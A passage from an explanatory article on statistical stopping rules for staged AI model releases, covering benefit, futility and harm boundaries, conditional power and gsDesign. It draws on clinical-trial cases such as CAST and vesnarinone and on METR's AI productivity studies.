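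In September 1988 the board reviewed data on 1,147 patients, having chosen to see the groups under coded labels. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients on "Drug X" and 19 among 571 on "Drug Y". These 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number expected by the end of the trial, which was meant to study long-term use. The board made no recommendation, kept the codes sealed and planned to meet again in six months.

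With groups of nearly equal size, the z-score is roughly the difference in deaths divided by the square root of total deaths, so 3 against 19 gives 16/√22, or 3.4. Drug Y was the active treatment and had more deaths, so by the usual convention the score was −3.4. DeMets and Friedman report that this would have crossed the harm boundary. But some deaths had not yet reached the database. Ten late reports, seven of them from the placebo group, changed the count to 10 against 22. The z-score shrank to about −2.1, which would not have crossed the boundary. If the board had stopped the trial in September because of the z-score, its evidence would have weakened within months.

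The difference then grew again, and in late January 1989 the coordinating centre, which was summarising the data every month, warned the sponsor. The board learned on 2 March which group was which. It asked the centre to verify the treatment codes and to search the clinics for unreported deaths. In mid-April the checks confirmed the trend, and by then the combined result for all three drugs had crossed the harm boundary.

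Most of the deaths had occurred in the encainide and flecainide comparisons. *Preliminary report* (1989), the trial's first publication in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gives 56 deaths from any cause among 730 patients on these two drugs (7.7%) and 22 among 725 on placebo (3.0%). Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests together numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The board recommended stopping both drugs after only about 15% of the planned events. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives final counts of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

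Moricizine had a slightly favourable trend at that point, so the board let its part of the trial continue but changed the design. Until then, every patient had received an active drug during the run-in period before randomisation, so nobody could tell whether the first doses were dangerous. The new design gave some patients a placebo during a two-week run-in. By July 1991 there had been 15 sudden deaths on moricizine during the run-in and 3 on placebo, and the board stopped that part too. An operator that gives a new model to all of its early testers, with nobody left on the old one, likewise can't tell whether the new model is causing early harm.

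Under the original one-sided design, 56 deaths against 22 would have counted as "no benefit shown". The board would surely have stopped the trial anyway, because the difference was large enough to act on without a formal boundary. But doctors outside the trial were already prescribing the drugs, and for them "no benefit shown" and "harmful" called for different actions. The board could point to a threshold for harm that it had fixed before any data existed. The sponsor immediately told regulators in the United States, Canada and Sweden, and the FDA sent an alert to physicians. An AI model that already has users is in a similar position to these drugs, unlike a treatment that nobody can get until a trial succeeds.

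It is hard to know how often harm surprises everyone like this. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman discuss nine trials, two of them designed as one-sided, but they chose the nine because they showed harm. Harm can appear even after an earlier randomised trial suggested benefit. DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999) describe the heart-failure drug vesnarinone, which seemed to cut deaths by more than half in a small trial, with 13 deaths on the drug and 33 on placebo. In a later trial with 3,833 patients, 292 patients died on the same dose and 242 on placebo.

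### A forecast speed-up and a measured slowdown

The closest AI counterpart is a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. It compared working with AI tools to working without them. This was not a staged release, but nearly everyone expected the tools to help.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". When developers could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

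Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economists had forecast a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts one of 38%. Earlier laboratory studies had found that AI assistance sped up coding tasks by 21% and 56%. Given these forecasts and findings, a one-sided test for a speed-up would have been easy to defend beforehand.

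That interval implies a z-score of about −2.2, where positive means faster. A one-sided test for a speed-up would have given only the result "no speed-up shown". The evidence of a slowdown was moderate, much weaker than the evidence of harm in the heart trial, where the z-score for deaths from any cause was −3.9. The estimate also depends somewhat on the analysis. The raw averages differed by 34%, and the researchers reduced this to 19% by adjusting for the AI tasks being slightly harder by chance. They warned that the result might not apply to small new projects or to code that a developer doesn't know well.

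After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, when it had made them slower. They were skilled and knew the code, so their mistake is evidence against the claim that somebody would catch harm without a test. Users will report a model that crashes or insults them, but an operator that relied on these developers' feedback would have heard that the tool was a success.

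The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and shouldn't be assumed to hold for current ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report on a second experiment that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

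The researchers consider even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed were holding back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. They think AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but they can't tell from their data by how much.

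Later evidence also points towards a speed-up. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR doubts that the speed-ups are as large as people report, partly because its own staff, who know about the earlier gap between perception and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, randomly assigned people to an older or a newer Anthropic model (Opus 4.6 or Fable 5), the same kind of comparison as in a staged release. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

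Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but only part of the gains carried over into software output. With agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

So the experts' expectation was wrong for one generation of tools, at least for these developers, and seems to be right for the next. In early 2025 the experts had no way of knowing whether it was right for the tools they had, and an operator about to release a new model is in the same position.

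### Two one-sided tests, each with its own level

The solution is to do what the heart trial's board did and use two one-sided tests like Kaiser's, one for benefit and one for harm. The board set each test's level at 2.5%, but the levels can differ. Each level caps the chance of a false alarm in that test's direction, and when the models are exactly equal, the chance of either false alarm is the sum of the two levels.

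The table shows four ways of setting the levels in the invented release, for a single look after 8,000 conversations per model. The last two columns give the chance of detecting a true change of 2.5 percentage points from the old model's 60%.

| Level for benefit | Level for harm | Declare benefit above | Declare harm below | Detects a 2.5-point gain | Detects a 2.5-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
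| 5% | None | 1.645 | Never | 95% | 0% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.96 | −1.96 | 90% | 89% |
| 4% | 1% | 1.75 | −2.33 | 93% | 81% |
| 2.5% | 10% | 1.96 | −1.28 | 90% | 97% |

Testing for benefit alone raises the chance of detecting the gain from 90% to 95%, but the operator can no longer formally detect the loss. Lakens suggests the split into 4% and 1% for researchers who mainly expect an effect in one direction but don't want to ignore the other. This split still detects the loss four times out of five. That seems sensible for a psychology experiment.

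An AI operator has more reason to make the opposite choice, as in the last row, because missing a harmful model usually does more damage than pausing a good one. One equally good model in ten would then trigger a false alarm about harm. Whether 10% is too high depends on what happens after a crossing, since a false alarm matters less if it leads to a day's pause than if it leads to a public withdrawal. DeMets and Friedman likewise say that the evidence required for harm and for benefit can differ, but they advise keeping the standard for benefit fixed. Otherwise an operator could loosen its standard of proof just by calling its test one-sided.

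Statsig warns its customers that running two one-sided tests reduces power. This is true if the operator allows a 5% false positive rate for the benefit test and then has to give half of it to the harm test. If the benefit test was already set at 2.5%, adding a harm test doesn't lower that rate, but the operator accepts some extra false alarms about harm.

A test for harm on the same metric can miss harm that appears elsewhere. In a trial of the drug daclizumab, which DeMets, Furberg and Friedman include among their nine, the designers planned a one-sided test of benefit at 5%. The trial ended early because more patients died in the treated group. The two groups did not differ on the outcome the treatment was meant to improve, so a harm boundary on that outcome would not have helped.

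### When to test for harm alone

An operator can sometimes drop the test for benefit instead. Bland and Altman's condition then applies in the other direction, so a large improvement must lead to the same action as no difference.

UCLA's *What are the differences between one-tailed and two-tailed tests?* describes a new drug that is cheaper than the existing one. A buyer who would switch for the price alone needs to know only whether the new drug works less well. An operator is in the same position when it is deciding whether to replace a model with a compressed version that costs less to run. It keeps the original if the solve rate falls and switches otherwise.

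The condition also fits many guardrail metrics, which are outcomes that a release must not worsen. *Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors* gives the example of a drug's side effects, since nobody needs to prove that a drug causes fewer of them than a placebo. For an assistant, the equivalent might be how often it crashes or reveals private data.

Using the whole 5% to test for harm makes the test somewhat more sensitive. After 2,000 conversations per model in the invented release, a one-sided test for harm has 80% power to detect a fall in the solve rate of about 3.9 percentage points at the 5% level, compared with about 4.3 points at the 2.5% level. But a result above the cut-off doesn't prove that the compressed model is as good as the original, because a smaller fall could easily have gone undetected.

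The operator also has to stick to its choice. If it plans to test only for harm at the 5% level, then sees a z-score of 1.7 and announces that the compressed model is better, it has run a second test at 5%. If the two models were identical, this procedure would wrongly report harm or benefit 10% of the time. An operator that might want to claim an improvement should set a significance level for benefit at the start.

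An improvement that looks too good is worth checking, even when it can't change the decision to release. If crash reports fall by 90% overnight, the update may have broken crash reporting.

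## Stopping for futility: when success has become unlikely

Suppose that halfway through the invented release, each model has solved 2,400 of its 4,000 requests. Nothing has gone wrong, but the operator was hoping for a 2.5-point improvement and must decide whether the second half is worth running. If the operator stops because it is now unlikely to prove a benefit, it has stopped for futility. The futility boundary is the z-score below which the operator stops for this reason.

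Stopping a study for futility means that the study is unlikely to show a benefit, though the drug or model being tested may still work. Ellenberg and Shaw (2022), in *Early Termination of Clinical Trials for Futility*, give the example of ACTIV-4b, a trial of drugs to prevent blood clots in people with Covid-19 who were not in hospital. It stopped early because only three clotting events had occurred among 558 participants, far too few for the trial to show a benefit even if the drugs did prevent clots.

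### Conditional power

Conditional power is the probability that the study will end in success, given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come. For simplicity, suppose the operator will run a single test for benefit after 8,000 conversations per model, with 90% power and a one-sided false-alarm rate of 2.5%. The new model then needs a final lead of about 121 solved requests. Halfway through, the models are level (a z-score of 0), so the new model must gain all 121 in the second half.

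If the new model really is 2.5 points better, it will gain 100 requests on average over the remaining 4,000 conversations per model, with a standard deviation of about 44. To succeed, it has to exceed that average by 21 requests, or 0.48 standard deviations, which has a 31.6% chance of happening. If the current trend continues instead, the average gain is zero, so the new model has to exceed the average by 2.77 standard deviations, and its chance of success is 0.3%.

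Anderson and Zhao (2025), in *Conditional Power*, give the general formula. With a final cut-off of 1.96, it is:

conditional power = 1 − Φ[(1.96 − z√t − θ(1 − t)) / √(1 − t)]

Here, t is the information fraction, z is the current z-score, and θ is the expected final z-score under the assumed effect. In the example, θ is 3.24 for the hoped-for improvement and 0 for the current trend.

According to Ellenberg and Shaw, trial committees commonly consider stopping when conditional power falls below a threshold of 10 to 20%. With any threshold in that range, the invented release continues under the first assumption and stops under the second, even though the data are the same. The rule "stop if conditional power is below 20%" is therefore incomplete until the operator chooses which assumption to use.

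### Predictive probability

An operator that doesn't want to rely on one assumed effect can use the predictive probability of success (also called predictive power). This is the average of the conditional power over all possible true differences, weighted by how plausible each one is. The weights combine the data so far with a prior, which expresses what the operator believed before seeing the data.

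With a flat prior, which treats all differences as equally likely, the halfway data give an estimate of zero for the true difference, with a standard error of 1.1 points. Adding this uncertainty to the random variation in the remaining conversations raises the standard deviation of the final lead from 44 to 62. A lead of 121 is then 1.96 standard deviations above zero, so the predictive probability of success is 2.5%.

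The table compares these forecasts. It also includes an optimistic assumption suggested by Ellenberg and Shaw, that the true effect equals the upper confidence limit of the interim estimate. The last column shows how far ahead the new model must be at the halfway look to avoid a stop if the threshold is 10%.

| Assumption about the second half | Chance of success if the models are level | Lead needed to continue |
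|---|---|---|
| New model is 2.5 points better, as hoped | 31.6% | −35 |
| New model is 1.4 points better (one-sided 90% limit) | 7% | 5 |
| Average over all differences, flat prior | 2.5% | 21 |
| Current trend continues | 0.3% | 33 |

The release continues under the first assumption even if the new model is 30 requests behind, but stops under the last even if the new model is 30 ahead.

Each assumption has a weakness. The hoped-for improvement of 2.5 points is 2.3 standard errors above what the operator has observed, so a forecast that relies on it ignores much of the evidence. The current trend is often mostly noise. *Conditional power and B-values*, another chapter of the gsDesign manual, works through CAPTURE, a heart-drug trial. After 350 patients, the drug group had 9.1 percentage points fewer bad outcomes than the placebo group. After 1,265 patients the difference was only 4.6 points,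 so a forecast based on the early trend would have been far too confident.

The choice of prior can change the predictive probability of success just as much. Vesnarinone, the heart-failure drug that seemed to save lives in a small trial, was doing badly halfway through the larger one. Ellenberg and Shaw report that its predictive probability of success was 28% with a prior taken from the small trial, and less than 0.01% with a prior that gave equal weight to a wide range of effects. They think a committee would be more likely to rely on the second figure, because one earlier trial is weak evidence.

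Anderson and Zhao answer the question "What is the conditional power?" with "It depends!" and a range of values. A committee with time to deliberate can work with a range, but an operator that wants a rule fixed in advance has to choose one value. The flat-prior average is probably the best default, because it uses the interim estimate and allows for its uncertainty. As a check, the operator can also calculate the chance of success assuming the hoped-for improvement. If even that chance is below 10%, there is little reason to continue.

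Committees also use information that the formulas leave out. In CIRT, a trial of an anti-inflammatory drug for heart disease, conditional power under the hoped-for effect was 28%, but the committee recommended stopping. Recent trials of similar drugs had found much smaller effects than CIRT was designed to detect, and the drug wasn't reducing inflammation.

### When the early data mislead

The same bad trend matters more as a study goes on. Ellenberg and Shaw describe an imaginary trial of a drug that is hoped to raise survival from 25% to 50%. So far, survival is slightly lower on the new drug than on the old one. Assuming the hoped-for effect holds for the rest of the trial, conditional power is 63% if this trend is seen a quarter of the way through, 17% if halfway and below 1% if two thirds.

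Some treatments take time to work. Salsbury, Oakley and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions*, warn that an early look can end a trial of a useful cancer drug before most patients have taken it long enough to benefit. They ask experts how long the delay might be, turn the answers into a prior, and use it to calculate the predictive probability. Anderson and Zhao give an example in which a drug does nothing for four months and then cuts the event rate by 40%. If the planner allows for the delay, the trial can continue past its first look even if patients on the drug are doing up to about 10% worse than the others. A coding assistant that takes people a few weeks to learn could show the same pattern, and an operator that expects this should schedule its futility look after the learning period.

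The interim data may also differ in kind from the final data. LUME-Lung 2, a lung-cancer trial, stopped for futility with a conditional power of about 10%, but its final analysis showed a significant benefit. The interim analysis used the investigators' judgements of whether each patient's cancer had progressed, while the final analysis used a central committee's. The committee disagreed with the investigators often enough that, with additional follow-up, the result changed. An operator that uses an automatic grader at its interim looks and human reviewers at the end runs the same risk.

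### Spending the miss rate

Stopping for futility never creates a false success, but it can end a release that would have succeeded. The miss rate, or beta, is one minus the power, so it is 10% in the invented release. Beta spending uses a spending function to limit how much of this 10% the futility boundary may use by each look.

If the new model is truly 2.5 points better, its z-score at a single look halfway through averages 2.29 and falls below 0 only 1.1% of the time. A futility boundary of 0 therefore uses 1.1 of the 10 percentage points. If the schedule allows 2 of those points by then, the boundary rises to 0.24, which is a lead of about 10 requests. At later looks, the calculation must also account for the releases that have already stopped.

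The boundary of 0 lowers power by only about a quarter of a percentage point, because most of the good models that it stops would have failed the final test anyway. It stops half of all releases that bring no improvement, but only 18% of those that help a little, with a true gain of 1 point. Schüler, Kieser and Rauch (2017) report in *Choice of futility boundaries for group sequential designs with two endpoints* that trials often use this boundary.

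Stricter futility boundaries stop more trials of effective drugs, so keeping the same power takes more patients. Anderson and Zhao compare three boundaries for a look at 40% of the data, in a trial with 90% power to detect a 30% lower event rate. The mildest stops the trial if the drug shows no benefit. It accounts for 1.9 percentage points of the 10% miss rate, and the trial needs 340 patients. The strictest stops the trial unless the event rate is at least 11% lower. It accounts for 6.6 points, and the trial needs 398 patients to keep the power at 90%. A trial at the strictest boundary still has an 80% chance of success if the hoped-for effect is real, and a 15% chance if the current trend continues.

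### Binding and non-binding boundaries

A futility boundary also removes some false successes, because some releases that would have passed by luck never reach the final test. The operator can take advantage of this only if the boundary is binding, which means the operator must obey it rather than being free to overrule it, as with a non-binding boundary.

Of 1,000 releases in which the new model is no better than the old one, about 25 pass by luck if the only test is a final one at 1.96. Adding a strict futility boundary of 1 at the halfway look stops every release in which the new model is less than 44 requests ahead at that point. This stops about 5 of the 25 lucky releases, so only about 20 pass.

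If the futility boundary is binding, the operator can use this slack to lower the final success boundary from 1.96 to 1.85. False successes then rise back to 25, the number the operator originally accepted, and good models are more likely to pass.

The lower success boundary is valid only if the operator stops whenever a model crosses the futility boundary. About 32 of the 1,000 useless models would finish above 1.85 if nobody stopped them halfway, so an operator that lowers the success boundary and then ignores every futility crossing has a false-alarm rate of 3.2% instead of 2.5%. With a non-binding futility boundary, the success boundary stays at 1.96. The false-alarm rate is then 2.0% if the operator always obeys the futility boundary and 2.5% if it never does, so the operator can decide case by case without exceeding 2.5%.

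The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft from an international council of regulators and drug companies, generally recommends non-binding futility rules, which allow a trial to continue after crossing the boundary, because the decision to stop may also depend on safety and other measures of benefit. Earlier FDA guidance accepts binding rules but warns that if a trial continues after crossing one, the agency will likely treat it as having failed to show efficacy, whatever the final result.

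Schüler and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate exactly how often a non-binding rule will stop good treatments, because that depends on when people choose to overrule it.

### Meta's design for A/B tests

Meta's researchers chose the binding approach for online experiments in *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026). The company's product teams either wait out a fixed test period or peek at the results and stop when they like them. The paper's design allows a look every day from day 5. At each look, software calculates the predictive probability that the estimated improvement will exceed the platform's usual threshold on the last day. If that probability is above an upper limit, the team launches the change. If it is below a lower limit, the team abandons the change. Otherwise, the test continues. A test that reaches its last day ends with the platform's usual kind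 of final test.

The researchers used about 100,000 simulated experiments to find the stopping boundaries and maximum length that gave the shortest tests on average. They required a false-alarm rate of at most 10% and power of at least 80%, and corrected for the correlation between one day's results and the next. The best design could run for up to 17 days, three more than the standard test, but averaged 8.16 days in simulation. Tests with O'Brien-Fleming boundaries averaged 9.01 days, and those with Pocock boundaries averaged 9.41.

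They then applied the design, without adjusting it further, to about 2,000 online experiments, some of which compared two identical versions. The mean duration was 7.97 days (95% interval 7.81 to 8.15), compared with 14 days for the standard test. The false-alarm rate and the power were consistent with their targets. The researchers calculated that a 43% shorter test would let Meta run 76% more experiments if every freed slot went to a new one.

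Early launches add false alarms, so a design that leaves the final threshold unchanged has to offset them elsewhere. Meta's design does this by abandoning tests early, which works only if the futility boundary is binding, meaning that teams must stop when a test crosses it. Perini and colleagues warn that teams often delay after a crossing, either to collect more data or to wait for guardrail metrics to settle. Delaying a launch wastes time but doesn't make false alarms more likely. Continuing after a futility crossing gives the test extra chances to reach the launch boundary by luck, so the false-alarm rate is no longer controlled.

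Their remedy is an automated agent that would carry out the stop and explain it in plain language. It could postpone a decision only if the data failed a quality check specified in advance. They sketch the agent but report no test of it. The figure of 7.97 days appears to assume that teams act on every boundary crossing immediately.

Automatic stopping suits a company that tests thousands of small changes, where wrongly abandoning one does little harm. A drug trial may be the only chance to learn about a treatment, so its committee has better reasons to overrule a boundary. But Meta's rule has only two boundaries, both on the metric the team wants to improve, and doesn't include the guardrails. If a change crosses the launch boundary on day 5 while complaints are rising, the rule gives the proposed agent no reason to wait. Teams that delay to check their guardrails weaken the statistics,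 but they may also be the only people looking for side effects.

An AI operator could adopt half of the proposal. Software can enforce futility stops, since continuing after one raises the false-alarm rate. Expansion can wait until somebody has checked the guardrails, since the check only delays it. If the operator wants the option to continue after a futility crossing, it should make the boundary non-binding and give up the unchanged final threshold.

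### Harm that a futility stop leaves unmeasured

Abandoning a release for futility doesn't show that the new model was harmless. If the two models have equal results at the halfway look, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about 2.1 points worse to 2.1 points better.

Suppose the new model is 2.5 points worse. With a futility boundary of 0, the operator stops 99% of such releases halfway, so users aren't exposed to the model in the second half. But at that point the z-score is below −1.96 only 62% of the time, compared with 89% if the release had run to the end. In more than a third of cases, the operator would drop a harmful model without clear evidence of harm, and might then use the same training data in the next version.

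In the larger vesnarinone trial, deaths crossed a beta-spending futility boundary, but the committee let the trial continue because patients on the drug reported a better quality of life and the trend in deaths had not crossed the harm boundary. Stopping for futility would have left doctors with one small, favourable trial and one unfinished, unfavourable trial. Continuing produced clear evidence that the drug increased deaths, but it also meant that more patients took a dangerous drug.

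This is why some trials don't use futility rules. Ellenberg and Shaw argue that if millions of people already use a treatment, showing that a benefit is unlikely may not persuade them to stop. The Women's Health Initiative tested hormone therapy in women after menopause. The trial continued long after it was clear that the therapy did not protect the heart, and it ended because of harm. A trial of testosterone in older men had no futility plan, partly because its investigators needed full data on the risks to the heart and prostate.

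After stopping, an operator can keep testing more easily than most trial investigators can. It can withdraw the model from users and then run it on stored requests until it knows whether the model was worse or merely no better. This exposes nobody to the model, but stored requests can't show everything, such as whether people come to depend on an assistant.

Futility rules are weakest in the first stages of a release, when harm matters most. In the earlier example, the 1% stage supplies less than 3% of the information. Suppose the new model's z-score is −3 after that stage. If the operator planned the whole release for 90% power and still assumes the hoped-for improvement, conditional power is 76%, so the release goes on to the next stage.

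## Stopping for harm: a boundary with its own error budget

An operator that has only a futility rule will expand the release even after a z-score of −3 at the 1% stage. A harm boundary covers this case by setting a z-score below which the data count as evidence that the new model is worse than the old one. To choose that z-score, the operator decides how often it will accept a false alarm about a model that is just as good as the old one, and how to divide that allowance among the interim looks.

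### Why a copied success boundary fails

A harm boundary should be less strict at early looks than a mirror image of the usual success boundary, which would require a test statistic of −4 to show harm if 4 is required to show benefit. Most success boundaries are of the O'Brien-Fleming type, which is strict at early looks. *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (2026) cites a review in which about 61% of published trials with stopping boundaries used this type. The early strictness makes sense for benefit, because nobody is hurt if the proof arrives at the third look instead of the first, but waiting that long to act on harm lets the harm continue.

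Suppose the operator of the invented release adds a look after 5% of the planned data, or 400 conversations per model. The O'Brien-Fleming-like schedule with a total error rate of 2.5% sets the success boundary at a z-score of 9.96. If the harm boundary is −9.96, the new model crosses it only if it solves about 25% or fewer of its requests while the old one solves 60%, a drop the operator would notice without a test.

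The operator can change the total false-alarm rate, the shape of the schedule, or both. The table shows how each change affects the look at 5% of the data. The last column gives the chance of detecting a new model whose true solve rate is 10 percentage points lower.

| Shape of the schedule | Total for harm | Harm boundary | Observed fall needed to cross it | Detects a true 10-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
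| O'Brien-Fleming-like | 2.5% | −9.96 | 35 points | Almost never |
| O'Brien-Fleming-like | 10% | −7.26 | 26 points | Almost never |
| Pocock-like | 2.5% | −2.87 | 10 points | 49% |
| Pocock-like | 10% | −2.40 | 8 points | 67% |

The shape of the schedule matters far more than the total allowance. Quadrupling the total barely changes an O'Brien-Fleming-like boundary at 5% of the data, because that schedule has allocated almost none of its allowance by then. A Pocock-like schedule has allocated about 8%. At the 1% stage of the earlier example, a Pocock-like harm boundary with a total of 10% is about −2.6, so the z-score of −3 crosses it and the release stops. The copied O'Brien-Fleming boundary is about −13, so the same z-score would not stop the release.

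The drawbacks of Pocock's boundary as a test of benefit matter little when it is used to test for harm. An operator wants a harm boundary to be easy to cross early, and it rarely stops a model that is truly better, so power falls very little.

### How large the budget should be

Tests for benefit conventionally use a one-sided significance level of 2.5%. Mütze and Friede (2020), in *Data monitoring committees for clinical trials evaluating treatments of COVID-19*, say that safety analyses have no agreed threshold and that ordinary stopping boundaries, when used for harm, generally have low power to detect it early.

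Their alternative is to chothe false-alarm rate for each look and accept whatever overall rate results. They simulated trials of 500 and 1,000 patients who joined over eight weeks, with a test for harm every week. When the drug made no difference, testing at 2.5% each week produced a false alarm in about 10% of trials, and testing at 5% did so in about 20%. They point out that this is a Pocock boundary with a higher overall false-alarm rate.

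The method suits a fast rollout because it is simple and the threshold doesn't get stricter when the operator looks more often. But the total error grows with the number of looks, so the operator should still calculate it beforehand. A spending function instead fixes the total error and makes the thresholds stricter as looks are added. With three equally spaced looks and a total error of 10%, the Pocock-like schedule sets the first harm boundary at −1.69. With six looks, the first boundary is −1.96, and the operator has to raise the total error to 20% to bring it back to −1.64.

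Mütze and Friede also warn that one bad outcome can make another look rarer. A patient who dies early can no longer need a ventilator, so a drug that kills people may appear to reduce ventilator use. They suggest counting patients who suffer either event. Similarly, users who give up on an assistant stop filing complaints, which can make complaints look rarer. An operator could count complaints and departures together.

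### Three boundaries at each look

The program gsDesign can calculate success, futility and harm boundaries together. In its manual, this design is type 7 when the futility and harm boundaries are binding and type 8 when they are not. gsDesign's *Futility and harm bounds for overall survival monitoring* describes this new method for trials that track deaths.

In a two-look version of the invented release, the operator looks halfway, after 4,000 conversations per model, and again at the end. The operator uses the O'Brien-Fleming-like schedule for success, sets the halfway futility boundary at 0, and keeps the program's default for harm, a Pocock-like schedule with a total of 10%. The halfway boundary is then 2.96 for success and −1.54 for harm. The last column of the table shows what happens to 1,000 new models that are exactly as good as the old one.

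| Solved requests halfway, compared with the old model | Decision | Equally good models, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 or more ahead | Stop for success | 2 |
| 1 to 129 ahead | Continue | 498 |
| Level, or up to 67 behind | Stop for futility | 438 |
| 68 or more behind | Stop for harm | 62 |

Both kinds of bad result end the test, so at the halfway point the harm boundary doesn't stop any release that the futility boundary would have let through. It only changes the conclusion. A model that is 30 requests behind goes back to its developers as a disappointment, while the operator investigates one that is 80 behind as a possible source of harm.

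The program calculates harm spending on the assumption that the two models are equal, so the 10% is a limit on false alarms. Beta spending, which sets the futility boundary, instead assumes that the hoped-for improvement is real. The harm calculation also ignores futility stops, so it overestimates false alarms at the final look. The schedule allows 62 false alarms per 1,000 by the halfway point and another 38 at the end, and the final harm boundary that would produce those 38 is about −1.52. But 438 of the models have already stopped for futility, including nearly all that would have finished that low. Only about 2 of the remaining 498 cross the final harm boundary, so the real false-alarm rate is about 6.4%, not 10%.

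The operator would have to raise the final harm boundary to about −0.6 to use the whole 10%, and a model 37 requests behind out of 8,000 would then count as harmful. That would be silly, and gsDesign's developers say they ignore futility stops to avoid it. The gsDesign change log lists ignoring these stops as a revision to the method, so boundaries copied from an older version may differ.

The manual's larger example is a trial with five yearly looks, 1,148 patients and 657 deaths. The trial has 90% power to detect a 25% lower death rate, with a one-sided false-alarm rate of 1.25% for benefit. The harm budget is again 10%. If the drug makes no difference and the committee obeys every boundary, about 4.2% of trials stop for harm and almost all the others stop for futility. If the drug works as hoped, the chance of a harm stop is 0.04%.

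With binding boundaries, the same trial needs 639 deaths instead of 657. The saving is small, and the developers usually recommend the non-binding version because committees want to use their judgement. An AI operator can calculate the harm boundary as non-binding and still have software automatically stop the release from growing if the z-score crosses it. People then decide whether to withdraw the model or resume the release, and resuming doesn't raise the false-alarm rate for benefit.

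The program never lets the harm boundary rise above the futility boundary, since it would be odd to call a model harmful when the futility rule would let the release continue. This normally has no effect because the harm boundary is much lower, but at very early looks a cautious futility boundary can be lower still. After 1% of the planned data, the default harm schedule on its own would give a boundary of −2.93. If the invented release used the futility schedule from the five-look trial, its futility boundary at that point would be about −3.1, and the program would lower the harm boundary to match. This is a concern in a staged release because the program would try to use the unspent allowance at later looks, when more people would be using the model. The operator can keep the harm boundary at −2.93 by switching off the futility test at the earliest looks.

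### The FDA's draft guidance on survival

Regulators have recently taken up a similar problem with cancer drugs. A trial may test whether a drug slows tumour growth while the drug's toxicity kills some patients. The FDA's draft *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (August 2025) says several drugs have acted against tumours but reduced survival. It recommends that every randomised cancer trial assess survival for signs of harm, even when that is not the trial's main goal.

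The draft recommends that large trials include interim looks for futility or harm early enough to limit how many patients take a dangerous drug. It also warns that early data are uncertain and that a trial can stop too soon. The looks should be timed by the number of deaths rather than by the calendar. Sponsors should state their boundaries for benefit, futility and harm in advance, give the effect size each boundary represents, and say whether the boundaries are binding.

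The FDA's draft guidance does not tell sponsors which boundary to use. As gsDesign's developers acknowledge, it does not require a 10% total, a Pocock-like schedule or a separate futility boundary. The FDA's *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents*, a list with entries up to May 2026, still marks the guidance as a draft, and no final version had appeared by early December 2026.

Committees could use firmer instructions. *6 choose 4* (Yung, Rufibach and colleagues, 2024) quotes the cancer specialist Mikkael Sekeres, who told an FDA workshop that it is "surprising how little guidance you're often given" on such a committee. For an AI operator, the most useful part of the draft is probably its complaint about survival data that sponsors collect without a plan. The FDA has often had to rely on simple descriptions of such data, and says the results are hard to interpret. Many dashboards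 of safety metrics presumably have the same problem.

### Why harm should need less evidence than benefit

The argument for unequal boundaries depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose the new model is 10 points worse and the operator misses this at the look at 400 conversations per model. If the next look comes at 2,000, the new model handles another 1,600 conversations and leaves about 160 more requests unsolved than the old model would have. If the new model is instead 2.5 points better and the operator wrongly halts it, users lose about 40 solved requests over the same period. With a harm boundary of −2.40, the operator misses the harmful model 33% of the time and halts the better one less than 0.1% of the time.

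Most false alarms therefore concern models that are about as good as the old one, so delaying them does users little harm. But engineers still have to investigate, other releases wait, and after enough false alarms people may stop taking alarms seriously.

How far to loosen the boundary depends on how common harmful models are. The table covers 1,000 hypothetical releases, of which 50 are 10 points worse than the old model and 950 are equally good. It shows how many the operator would halt at the look after 400 conversations per model.

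| Harm boundary | Harmful models halted, of 50 | Equally good models halted, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| −9.96 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.87 | 24 | 2 |
| −2.40 | 34 | 8 |
| −1.64 | 44 | 48 |

Moving the boundary from −2.87 to −2.40 catches about nine more harmful models and halts about six more good ones. That is worthwhile if missing a harmful model is at least as bad as halting a good one. Moving it again to −1.64 catches about 11 more harmful models and halts 40 more good ones, so it is worthwhile only if missing a harmful model is nearly four times as bad. If only 5 of the 1,000 models were harmful, the move from −2.87 to −2.40 would halt about seven good models for each additional harmful one it caught. An operator that checked its past releases for harm and found none may reasonably require stronger evidence before halting than one whose last few releases went wrong.

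How much an error matters also depends on the kind of harm. Users can often retry a request that the system failed to solve, but a leak of private data can't be undone. A single harm budget for all metrics would ignore this difference.

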